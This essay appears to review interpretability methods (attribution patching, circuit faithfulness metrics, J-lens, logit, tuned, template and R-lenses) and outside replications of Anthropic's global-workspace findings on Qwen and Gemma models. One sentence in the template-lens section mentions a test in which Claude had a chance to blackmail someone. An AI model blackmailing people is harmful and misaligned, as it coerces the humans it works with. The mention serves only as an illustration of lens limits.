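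Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, and using the difference in logits as the score. The strength of the noise also matters. When Méloux and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the circuits changed, and the overlaps were most erratic at around 0.2.

Tests of a finished circuit have similar problems. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change considerably when researchers make seemingly minor changes to how they disable the rest of the model.

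For example, Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on the original prompt and b′ is its score on the other prompt. Suppose that the full model prefers "Anna" to "Tom" by 3 logits and the circuit does so by 2.4. If the other prompt replaces the second "Tom" with an unrelated name, the model has no preference, so b′ is 0 and the faithfulness is 80%. If the other prompt has "Anna" in that place, the model prefers "Tom" by 3 logits, b′ is −3 and the faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85%, so the circuit would fail with one prompt and pass with the other. In practice m would probably change as well, since the disabled edges carry different values.

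A gradient estimate should use the same prompts and the same score as the exact measurement it is checked against. Otherwise, any difference between them could come from the settings rather than the approximation. It also helps to compare two reasonable versions of exact patching. If a conclusion changes between them, a more accurate gradient method won't make that conclusion more reliable.

### Circuits that change with the estimator

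In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models with two to four billion parameters. On the same example, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani then built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

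Part of the reason may be that EAP-IG strongly favors MLPs in some models. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in its circuits were MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components, 26 of which are MLPs. A circuit with a tenth of the components, nearly all of them MLPs, has to include most of the model's MLPs whatever the task, which makes high overlap between tasks almost inevitable.

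Still, some of Li and Subramani's conclusions hold with both methods. They disabled each task's circuit and compared the accuracy the model lost on that task with the average loss from disabling the other tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so both results suggest that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are not very specific to a task. With both methods, circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons appeared across examples of a task. Researchers could therefore use either method to judge whether circuits are specific to a task, but they would reach different conclusions about which components belong to a circuit.

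Both methods are estimates, so comparing them can't show which is closer to exact patching. RelP is a plausible choice because its estimates correlate highly with exact patching in GPT-2 Large, but that result is for one task and a much smaller model.

EAP-IG's circuits also vary when only the sample changes. Méloux and colleagues found more of this variation in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, so results from the smaller model may overstate how stable the method is. On IOI, some of the circuits from their seven versions of the gradient method barely overlapped. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of inputs, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how much more accurate circuits would vary.

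Evidence from large models is scarce. The largest model on which Kramár and colleagues checked gradient estimates against exact patching has 12 billion parameters, and the largest in the RelP study has about seven billion. The most recent of these studies, by Li and Subramani, used models smaller than either. These results don't show how accurate the estimates are in a model the size of Chinchilla 70B, where researchers would most need them.

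### Checking the top candidates exactly

Researchers can check the estimates with exact patching. Nanda suggests using attribution patching to find the most promising activations and then patching only those exactly. Kramár and colleagues turned this into a procedure that sorts components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, then patches them exactly, starting with the largest. For the Chinchilla prompt, checking the top 1,024 neuron activations takes 1,024 forward passes, compared with 2.7 billion to check them all.

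This procedure tolerates many kinds of error. If an unimportant component ranks high, the exact measurement corrects the mistake. An important component can rank much too low and still be among the 1,024. Syed and colleagues found a similar benefit for edges on the Python documentation task, where using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest gave better circuits than EAP alone.

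The procedure can't recover a component that the gradient estimate ranks too low for anyone to check. In the saturation example, the estimate was 1,100 times too small, which could easily move an important component from the top of the list to somewhere among the millions of others. AtP\* makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Kramár and colleagues therefore also test the remaining unchecked components. They patch many random subsets of them and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. From these differences, they calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect, at a confidence level such as 99%. Patching more subsets lowers the limit. The calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up and that the measured effects are approximately normally distributed.

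When components can replace each other, their individual effects don't add up to their joint effect. Suppose two heads both supply the right answer and the output depends on whichever signal is stronger. Patching one head changes almost nothing because the other still supplies the answer, so both heads look unimportant under exact patching. Patching both removes the answer. A gradient estimate may do better here. If the output depends on a smooth version of the maximum and the two signals are equally strong, the gradient assigns half of the joint effect to each head. Both heads would then be on the list of important components, and checking that list with exact patching would wrongly remove them.

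Patching random subsets of heads can reveal such a pair, but the signal is weak. If each subset includes each head with a probability of 3%, a subset that contains one head of the pair also contains the other 3% of the time, so the estimated effect of either head is only about 3% of their joint effect. Patching the top candidates in pairs or groups is more likely to find the pair if both heads are among those candidates.

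Averaging over many prompts can also hide a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to a particular name. If a component has an effect of 1 on one prompt in 100 and none on the others, its average effect is 0.01, and it would rank low even if every component were patched exactly. A researcher who cares about rare behavior needs to look at the results for individual prompts.

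Checking only the top-ranked components also isn't enough to support claims about the whole model. Suppose a study claims that 80% of the total effect comes from the second half of the network. The total includes millions of small effects that nobody has measured exactly. If the gradient underestimates them more in early layers than in late ones, the percentage will be wrong even if the estimate for every checked component is right. Exactly measuring a random sample of components from each half would address this, because the sample doesn't depend on the gradient's ranking.

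## Replacing one lens with another

Fitting a J-lens on only 10 prompts still takes ten backward passes for every dimension of the residual stream. The logit lens and the tuned lens need none through the model's layers, so using one of them instead can save more compute than reducing the number of prompts. But each measures something different from a J-lens, and only some findings hold up after the switch. Which ones do depends largely on the layer they concern.

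### The comparison on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues evaluated all three lenses with the reading test they also used to compare different numbers of fitting prompts. Its six sets of prompts cover two-step questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. They used only single-token concepts and read each prompt at one position chosen in advance.

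The score is the normalized area under the curve of pass@k, the share of concepts found among the top k tokens, against log k. Suppose that k runs from 1 to K and that a concept's best rank at any layer is r. The lens misses the concept for every k below r and finds it from r onwards, so the concept's contribution is

1 − log r / log K

and the normalized area is the average contribution over all concepts. With K = 100, a concept at rank 1 contributes 1, one at rank 2 contributes 0.85 and one at rank 10 contributes 0.5. Falling from first to second place costs as much as falling from 50th to 100th. The score also depends on K, since rank 10 contributes 0.67 if K is 1,000. Two studies can therefore compare their areas only if they used the same range of k.

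The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was narrow on two-step questions and word associations. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the reading position is a period or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content.

The test counts a concept found at any layer, so the narrow lead on two-step questions doesn't show that the two lenses are interchangeable in the middle of the network. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the network's depth it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On the face drawn in punctuation marks and on a protein sequence, the logit lens gave mostly noise until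 the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the weaknesses of the other lenses, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

### Causal tests and next-token predictions

A lens can rank the right concept highly without finding the direction the model uses in its computation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated their causal test with all three lenses. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swaps with J-lens vectors also produced the matching new answer substantially more often on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On these questions, the J-lens is only slightly better than the other lenses for reading the intermediate concept, but much better for changing the answer.

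Anyone repeating the removal test will have to decide where to remove the vector. According to the text, it is removed at the reading position, but according to the results caption, it is removed at all positions, except in the poetry task.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are scored on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was the worst, and even the logit lens was closer to the model's output through most of the network. A replicator who used this score could conclude that the J-lens doesn't work, and in the GPT-2 reimplementation the logit lens did beat it on a similar score. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor predictions desirable, because they want a lens that shows intermediate concepts. But a lens made of random numbers would also predict badly, so the evidence for the J-lens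 has to come from the reading and causal tests.

### Why a trained lens can skip the intermediate concept

On the question about Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards. "Mars" also appeared in some of these layers, but lower in the list. A simplified example shows how training can cause this.

Suppose that a middle layer contains either 0 or 1 unit of "Mars". The later layers pass this on and, if there is more than half a unit, also add one unit of "red". With x for the amount of "Mars", the final vector is

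x · Mars + s(x) · red

where s(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5. In the training data, "red" is present at the end whenever "Mars" was present in the middle. A linear map trained to predict the final vector therefore turns one unit of "Mars" into one unit of each. The tuned lens is trained on the next token, which is "red", so it has even less reason to keep "Mars".

The J-lens uses the slope of s(x) at the values that occur. The function is flat at both x = 0 and x = 1, so slightly more "Mars" adds no "red", and the J-lens turns "Mars" into "Mars" alone. Nanda explains the difference similarly, saying that an infinitesimal increase in a concept is too small to trigger further processing. Real networks have less abrupt thresholds, so the J-lens will still show some later computation.

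The same flatness makes attribution patching miss saturated attention heads, whose effects researchers want to measure. Here it helps, because it keeps the answer from crowding out the intermediate concept.

Skipping ahead is only a problem if the intermediate concept is what the researcher is looking for. *Surrogate Fidelity* studies tasks such as yes-or-no questions, where the logit lens can follow how strongly the model leans towards one answer:

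log-odds at layer ℓ = norm(h_ℓ) · (u₊ − u₋)

Here u₊ and u₋ are the unembedding vectors of the two answers. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same number, which cancels in the log-odds, so the calculation doesn't need the rest of the vocabulary. A tuned lens is a sensible check on such a measurement because both lenses should show the answer. If they disagree in the middle layers, it may be because the model stores the answer along a different direction there, which a trained map can correct.

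### Agreement by depth

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another. At each layer of Sonnet 4.5, they calculated the average cosine similarity between two lenses' vectors for the same token. They then ran the lenses on ordinary text and checked how similar the resulting lists were and how often their top tokens matched.

| Depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
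| 0–33% | Vectors nearly at right angles, top tokens almost never the same | Vectors close to the logit lens's (cosine about 0.9), but different top tokens |
| 38–58% | Cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7, top tokens still mostly different | Top tokens differ from those of both other lenses |
| 62–92% | Lists become steadily more similar | Lists remain different from both |
| Last few layers | Nearly identical | Nearly identical to both |

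In the first third of the model, the logit and tuned lenses have similar vectors but give different lists. The cosine misses the main source of this difference because it compares only the lenses' matrices, and the tuned lens also adds a constant vector, b_ℓ. When the researchers left out b_ℓ, the two lists became nearly identical. So at these depths the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens mainly because it adds the same correction for every prompt, and it has learned little about how to read the activation.

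Between 38% and 58%, a cosine of 0.7 can look like good agreement. But two vectors of length 1 with that cosine share a component of length 0.7, and the rest of each has length √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71. The part that differs is as large as the part they share. Suppose that the J-lens vector is the right direction for a concept and an activation contains 5 units of it. Removing the logit-lens vector instead leaves

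5 × (1 − 0.7²) = 2.55 units

or about half of the concept. This may be part of the reason why removing logit-lens vectors had a smaller effect.

From about 62% of the way through this model's layers, the logit lens is often good enough for reading. That boundary may lie elsewhere in other models, so a replicator who plans to rely on the logit lens should first compare the two lenses on a small sample. If "spider" appears near the top of the logit lens's list, and doesn't on unrelated prompts, fitting a J-lens adds little to the claim that the concept is present. But failing to find "spider" in the middle layers doesn't show that it's absent, because the logit lens may be unable to read it there.

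Claims about where concepts first appear depend much more on the lens. In Sonnet 4.5, readable content begins at around 38% of the model's depth with the J-lens, but would seem to begin at around 60% with the logit lens alone. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens could also miss concepts in earlier layers, since the first third of the model may contain them in a form it can't read.

They have some evidence, independent of any lens, of a change at that depth. When they gave the model a blend of two words' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions, the activations in early layers changed gradually too. From about a third of the way through the network, the activations switched abruptly from one concept to the other. The researchers also used the weights alone to calculate how strongly MLP neurons and attention heads are connected, and found unusually strong connections where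 the readable range begins. Both results suggest that processing changes there, but they don't suggest that earlier layers lack concepts the model could put into words.

### A full rerun with the logit lens

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran their whole protocol with both lenses. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model with 32 layers, and asked it questions that contained a falsehood. One asked for the population of London, the capital of France. They tested whether the correct capital, "Paris", was readable inside the model when it went along with the mistake.

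The 125 prompts combined 25 facts with five ways of presenting a falsehood. The model answered 29 of them wrongly. It accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the question took them for granted, but only one to four when the prompt stated them openly and asked for the truth. This main finding is based only on the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on a lens.

The lens matters for the next claim, that the model often represents the truth while saying something false. Davide and Collovà counted the truth as present if the right word was among the top ten tokens. They used the layers between 61% and 94% of the depth, where the J-lens found the truth in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. The counts at other depths were also close:

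| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Found only by the J-lens | Found only by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

In the early layers, the lenses disagreed in both directions, which Davide and Collovà interpret as noise. Some of it may come from their lens, which they fitted on 100 text sequences instead of 1,000. Between 61% and 94%, all four disagreements favored the J-lens, but the exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six disagreements. Six that all favored the same lens would give p = 0.031.

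The difference of four also depends on the cutoff. In each of these four cases, the right word was at rank 8 or 9 with the J-lens and between 17 and 21 with the logit lens. With a cutoff at rank 25, the logit lens would have found all four as well. The J-lens's count stays at 25 cases, so its lead would disappear. The conclusion that the truth is usually readable therefore survives the switch to the logit lens, but it is less certain that the J-lens is better at detecting it.

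Neither lens has a measured false-positive rate in this study, which makes the extra detections harder to judge. On a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the J-lens listed several painters at 16% of the model's depth, where the logit lens showed nothing related. A list of painters can include the right one even if the model has not yet connected him with the painting. A useful control would count how often each lens's top ten includes an equally well-known but wrong painter whom the prompt doesn't mention.

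Davide and Collovà also tried to make the model give the right answer by removing the direction for the false word. Of the 25 cases in which the J-lens had shown the right answer, removing the J-lens direction restored the right word in 13, and removing the logit-lens direction restored it in 12. The two interventions produced identical text in nine cases. The counts of 13 and 12 appear to come from an automatic search for the right word, which the researchers found unreliable. Human annotators accepted 11 corrections from removing the J-lens direction.

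From this, Davide and Collovà conclude that someone who only wants to intervene can skip fitting a J-lens. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it, because a moderate advantage for the J-lens remains possible. Three cases worked only with the J-lens direction and two only with the logit-lens direction, so the J-lens success rate was 4 percentage points higher, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −13 to +21.

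This result may also be consistent with the clear advantage that Gurnee and colleagues found in their causal tests. Davide and Collovà intervened only in later layers, where the two lenses tend to have similar vectors. They also removed the word the model was about to use in its answer, and the unembedding vector is well suited to removing such a word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" halfway through a calculation requires the direction that the next steps use, which the unembedding vector may approximate poorly.

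### The template lens

The J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens output only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so none can show a concept that takes several tokens as a single entry. In a test where Claude had a chance to blackmail someone, the J-lens showed only "black" and "ext". This can also complicate replications, because a word that is one token in Claude's vocabulary may be several in another model's. Davide and Collovà had to leave 15 items out of their counts for this reason.

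Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens to get around this limit. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear and never use it earlier. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. They then calculated the word's vector, or template, as

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

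where μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway. If two directions are uncorrelated and λ is negligible, a difference of 2 along a direction with variance 4 becomes 0.5, while a difference of 1 along a direction with variance 0.25 becomes 4.

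This calculation contains no gradients, but under certain conditions it gives nearly the same vector as a J-lens. Let g(x) be the probability that word w comes next, given the activation x. If x follows a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma states that

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is an average gradient, much like the one the J-lens uses. Suppose g is 1 in contexts where w comes next and 0 elsewhere. If a share p of contexts have w next, the average on the right equals p(μ_w − μ), so the right side is the template multiplied by p. Activations are not Gaussian, so the match is only approximate.

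In tests with 126 two-step questions and 112 swaps, the J-lens got much worse as the intermediate concept took up more tokens, while the template lens stayed about as good. For example, swapping the templates for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors of each name's first token did not.

The two lenses performed about equally well for single-token concepts. On these prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swaps, but on the original set of 50 two-step questions it was better at reading and worse at swaps. With only 50 questions, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so neither ranking is strong evidence of a real difference.

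The template lens has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses. It learns from contexts in which a word is about to appear, so in early layers it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. A few words also appear near the top of many lists for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them. In the final layer, the next word was among the top ten in only 67% of cases, even though the researchers counted only words that had a template.

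Templates also take more compute than the J-lens when they have to cover many words. Each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so at 300 per word, 12,700 words take 3.8 million passes, plus the work of writing the passages. For a model with a width of 5,120, a 25-prompt J-lens takes 128,000 backward passes and covers the whole vocabulary. Templates for only ten words would take about 3,000 passes, but 3,000 activations are too few to reliably estimate a 5,120-dimensional covariance matrix. A researcher would have to estimate that matrix from other text, which could change the templates.

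Researchers studying Qwen3.6-27B can avoid this work because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for that model. The lens's larger version has 13,731 entries, including phrases such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

### The R-lens

The R-lenses in the same upload use 25 prompts. They take as many backward passes as a J-lens with the same number of prompts, but use the modified gradients of relevance patching.

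Their backward pass also has a special rule for layers that multiply two numbers when both depend on the input. Suppose that the numbers are 2 and 3 and that both are proportional to the input. The gradient multiplied by the input gives

3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12

although the product is only 6. The R-lens halves the gradient at this point, so that the result matches the product.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, from 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. The uploader reports clearer readings in early layers but gives no scores. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. For two of these, the uploader tried several versions of the gradient rules and kept the one with the best readings. The uploader did no such selection for the J-lenses, so a fair comparison needs prompts that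 were not used in the selection.

These new pairs of lenses could help explain the good results of the J++-lens, which combined modified gradients with clusters and labelled questions. The two lenses in each pair share the same prompts, target layer and forward pass. Running the six published sets of prompts on both would therefore show how much the modified gradients contribute, without further fitting.

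### The objection that the Jacobian adds little

Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, criticizes the J-space, which he treats as the basis for all the other experiments. His main complaint is that it can't serve as a falsifiable measure of consciousness. He also notes that Gurnee and colleagues concede that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure" they found with the J-lens. If a 2020 method that requires no fitting already shows much of the structure, it is fair to ask what the Jacobian adds.

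In the same passage, Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as somewhat less reliable, particularly in earlier layers. Their comparisons support this. The logit lens scored lower on all six sets of prompts, its vectors had weaker causal effects, and it missed most of what the J-lens showed between 38% and 58% of the model's depth. However, the developers were testing their own method on Claude, and outsiders can't repeat those tests. The comparison on Minerva-7B also favors the J-lens, but its four extra detections are much weaker evidence.

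Nanda finds the quantitative comparison persuasive but much less interesting than the existence of the cognitive space. In practice he would choose the J-lens over the logit lens, partly because fitting it on 10 prompts is feasible even for the largest models. He doesn't consider the J-lens canonical and expects there are many other ways to read the same space.

He explains the advantage by how models recall facts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it has read the rest of the phrase. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word there, but it may well come up later. The logit lens treats the activation as a prediction of the next token, whereas the J-lens also counts effects on later ones. This fits the earlier result that J-lens variants limited to a single token were only mildly better than the logit lens, so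 most of the measured gain seems to come from including later tokens rather than from correcting the directions at the current one.

The success of the logit lens supports the claim that models store intermediate concepts in a readable form, because the finding then doesn't depend on one new method. But the two lenses aren't independent, because they use the same unembedding matrix. J_ℓ also approaches the identity towards the end of the network, so their readings there have to agree whether or not they are correct. The concept directions from average differences between activations are a better check, since they use neither the Jacobian nor the unembedding matrix.

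The objection is stronger against the claim that the J-lens is a better tool. For reading later layers, or checking whether a concept appears anywhere in a two-step question, the gain may be too small to justify fitting one. The objection is weaker for swaps and claims about depth, where the differences on Claude were large. On a model as wide as Minerva-7B, fitting a lens on 10 prompts takes 40,960 backward passes, a tenth of what Davide and Collovà used. Researchers who want to make claims about swaps or depth therefore have little reason to rely on the logit lens alone.

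## Repeating a result on open or smaller models

Outside researchers have to test Anthropic's claims about Claude on other models. If a result also appears in a second model, the claim holds more widely than Anthropic showed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, it may be true of Claude but not of the second model, or the second model may be unable to do the task, in which case there is no intermediate step for the lens to detect.

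Replicators can check whether a model can do the task by asking it the questions, without using a lens. A swap needs two checks per prompt, because changing "spider" to "ant" can produce "6" only if the model can identify the spider and also knows how many legs an ant has. Suppose a model passes each check on 60% of prompts, independently. Even a perfect swap would then succeed on only about 36% of prompts, well below the 70% that Gurnee and colleagues found on Sonnet 4.5. Replicators can avoid this by keeping only the prompts that pass both checks, but the remaining questions will be easier.

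Testing several sizes of one model family helps separate the other two explanations. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has J-lenses for Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters, fitted in the same way. Neuronpedia's *jacobian-lens* page announced lenses for ten more Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. If an experiment fails on the two smallest Qwen models and works on the larger ones, size probably matters, although the largest also differs in being a mixture-of-experts model. If it fails at every size even though the models answer the questions correctly, the claim is more likely to be false or specific to Claude.

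### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic had asked Nanda to write *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* and gave him an advance draft. In its introduction to the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Anthropic calls the work an independent replication of some of its findings. Nanda works for a competitor and reports his failures openly, but Anthropic chose him as the reviewer, and he writes that he already suspected models have such a space.

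| Experiment | What it tests | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Whether swapping a concept changes what the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Directed modulation | Whether an instruction to think about something brings it into the J-space | Moderate success |
| Layer structure | Whether the layers form bands with similar J-lens vectors | Similar bands, but less clean |
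| Multilingual prompts | Reading and swapping a concept when the prompt is in another language | Success for both |
| Misspelled words | Finding the intended word | Success |
| Word associations | Finding a concept that the prompt suggests but doesn't name | Low scores, counted as a success |
| Two-step questions | Reading and swapping the intermediate concept | Weak effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
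| Poetry | Finding and changing a planned rhyme | Failure |
| Arithmetic | Finding and changing intermediate results | Failure |

To study the layer structure, the researchers compared the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers. Neighboring layers with similar vectors appear as squares in the resulting chart. Nanda saw four or five bands, and two or three overlapping ones seemed to make up the workspace. Qwen therefore has some layered structure, but a single continuous workspace is harder to identify in it than in Claude.

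The verdict on word associations depends on judgment. Nanda's dataset accepted only one right answer per prompt, which makes the task very hard. When he looked at individual examples, relevant words ranked much higher than others, and he couldn't explain the results as merely an effect on the next token. His argument is reasonable, but he made it after seeing the low score. He could have tested it by listing the acceptable words for each prompt beforehand.

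The scores also differ from Anthropic's. For reading, the replicators used the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks, which depends mostly on the best ones. If the concept comes first on one question and 1,000th on nine others, the harmonic mean is

10 / (1 + 9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

A lens that puts the concept tenth on all ten questions gets almost the same score, 10. On Gurnee and colleagues' area score with K = 1,000, this lens would score 0.67 and the other 0.10. For swaps, the replicators measured how much the probability of the new answer changed, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the new answer came first. A rise from 1% to 20% would improve the score on Qwen but usually wouldn't count as a success on Claude.

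Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims, but the clear successes in the table are on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. The tests that most clearly involve several internal steps (two-step questions, poetry and arithmetic) failed or gave ambiguous results. So the replication is fairly good evidence that Qwen has readable concepts in its middle layers, but weak evidence that it reasons with them as Claude seems to. Nanda's confidence in the reasoning claim rests largely on Anthropic's experiments, which he found hard to explain any other way.

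Qwen's vocabulary also led to a finding that isn't in Anthropic's paper. The vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, and on ambiguous sentences the J-lens often showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognized puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often. But they had chosen prompts where the J-lens showed these tokens prominently, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so the tokens' causal role is uncertain. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that a single-token lens can't show. If so, a replication on Llama could miss these representations even though Llama has them.

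### Why France and Paris are a poor test

On the two-step questions, swapping the answer in Qwen turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediate concept, whose effect had at first looked like a weak success. Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris.

Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model may first work out "France" and then use it to look up "Paris". But Nanda describes a simpler possibility, in which champagne activates a general direction for Frenchness while the word "capital" activates a direction for capital cities. The two add up to "Paris", and the model never uses "France" as a step. Let f stand for Frenchness, g for the Chinese equivalent, n for "is a country" and k for "is a capital". The J-lens vectors would then be

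France = f + n, Paris = f + k

China = g + n, Beijing = g + k

A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors. For the intermediate concepts and for the answers, the differences are

China − France = g − f

Beijing − Paris = g − f

Swapping the countries and swapping the answers push the activation in the same direction and can differ only in strength. Both a two-step computation and the simpler one predict that swapping "France" for "China" will change the answer to "Beijing", so this result can't distinguish them. Comparing the layers where the swaps take effect can't either. Even in a model that works in two steps, swapping the answers early would also turn "France" into "China", so both swaps would take effect at the same depth.

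In the spider question, there is no obvious reason for the difference between "ant" and "spider" to resemble the difference between "6" and "8". Bees also have six legs and octopuses eight, so many unrelated pairs of animals would need to share one direction. On Claude, intermediate swaps were more effective than answer swaps in the middle layers, so Nanda considers the simpler explanation unlikely there.

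The Qwen result is therefore inconclusive rather than negative, and Qwen may still reason in two steps on harder questions. Replicators can screen their prompts before running any swaps by calculating the cosine between the two differences. A value near 1 means the pair can't distinguish between the explanations. This screening takes almost no computing once the lens exists, and it would counteract the ability check's tendency to leave only easy questions.

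### Four smaller models

After checking the code of *JLence*, avalur repeated the paper's experiments on the same Qwen and Gemma models and reports that five of six findings reproduced. The description avalur worked from was a post by Nikolenko, and several of the close numerical matches are with that post's figures for small models. Those matches show that two people got similar numbers, but they don't show that small models behave like Claude.

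One of the five findings is that the J-lens reads "Paris" in the middle layers when the prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranked first at layer 6 and "Paris" was near the top by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens didn't show "Paris" until about layer 22. This is good evidence that the J-lens can read something in small models that the logit lens misses. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can get from the tower to "Paris" without using "France". The Leaning Tower of Pisa would be a better test, because it suggests "Pisa" while the answer is "Rome".

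In another of the five successes, the J-lens matched Qwen2.5-7B's own next token 11% of the time at layer 19, compared with 3% for the logit lens. On Claude, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so this success doesn't replicate anything Anthropic found.

avalur also repeated Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China", and all four answers again changed to match. As a control, avalur applied the same swap to a prompt about Germany, whose capital should have remained Berlin. The numbers are the probabilities of each word before and after the swap.

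| Model | Continent, in the prompt about France | Capital, in the prompt about Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Europe 0.70 → Asia 0.70 | Berlin 0.48 → 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Europe → Asia (0.88 → 0.90) | Beijing stays at about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9b, instruction-tuned | Europe → Asia 0.96 | Berlin 0.58 → Beijing 0.72 |

The control can fail if the vectors for European countries overlap. Suppose the vectors for "France" and "Germany" have a cosine of 0.8, "China" is at right angles to both, and all three have length 1. An activation with 5 units of "Germany" then appears to contain 4 units of "France". The swap subtracts these and adds 4 units of "China". This leaves 5 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 units along the "Germany" direction, so "China" is now stronger. With a cosine of 0.2, the swap would move only 1 unit and leave "Germany" at 4.8.

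avalur suggests that the control improves with size, because it fails at 1.5 billion parameters and holds at 7 billion. But it fails again at 9 billion, in a different model family, and there is only one control country. Differences between Qwen and Gemma are an equally plausible explanation.

### The finding that failed on small models

Gurnee and colleagues claimed that the J-space is selective, meaning that Claude needs it for flexible reasoning but not for routine tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude answered "French" if asked which language a Spanish passage was in, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The models in avalur's test also named the wrong language, but they continued the passage in French. The two tests may not be equivalent, because Gurnee and colleagues swapped only at the tokens of the question, while avalur describes which layers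 the swap covered but not which token positions. A swap that also covered the passage would be more likely to affect the continuation.

avalur then removed J-space directions and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b gave these results:

| Task | Loss after removing J-space directions | Loss after removing random directions |
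|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

avalur counts this as a failure because the two losses on reasoning are nearly the same. That is a sensible criterion, but it ignores the second row. Removing J-space directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt reasoning less. This is the direction that the original claim predicts. Without error bars, the difference could be noise, but the result is less clearly negative than avalur's label suggests. The experiment also removed 40 fixed directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each position.

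On the Qwen models, avalur chose the directions separately for each input, as Anthropic did. After the directions were removed, reasoning scores stayed the same or improved. They improved because the models had often written a blank to fill in, as in an exam, and removing the directions suppressed this habit, so the gains are weak evidence about reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-step questions correctly before the directions were removed, and a small model needs a similarly high starting score for a drop to be informative.

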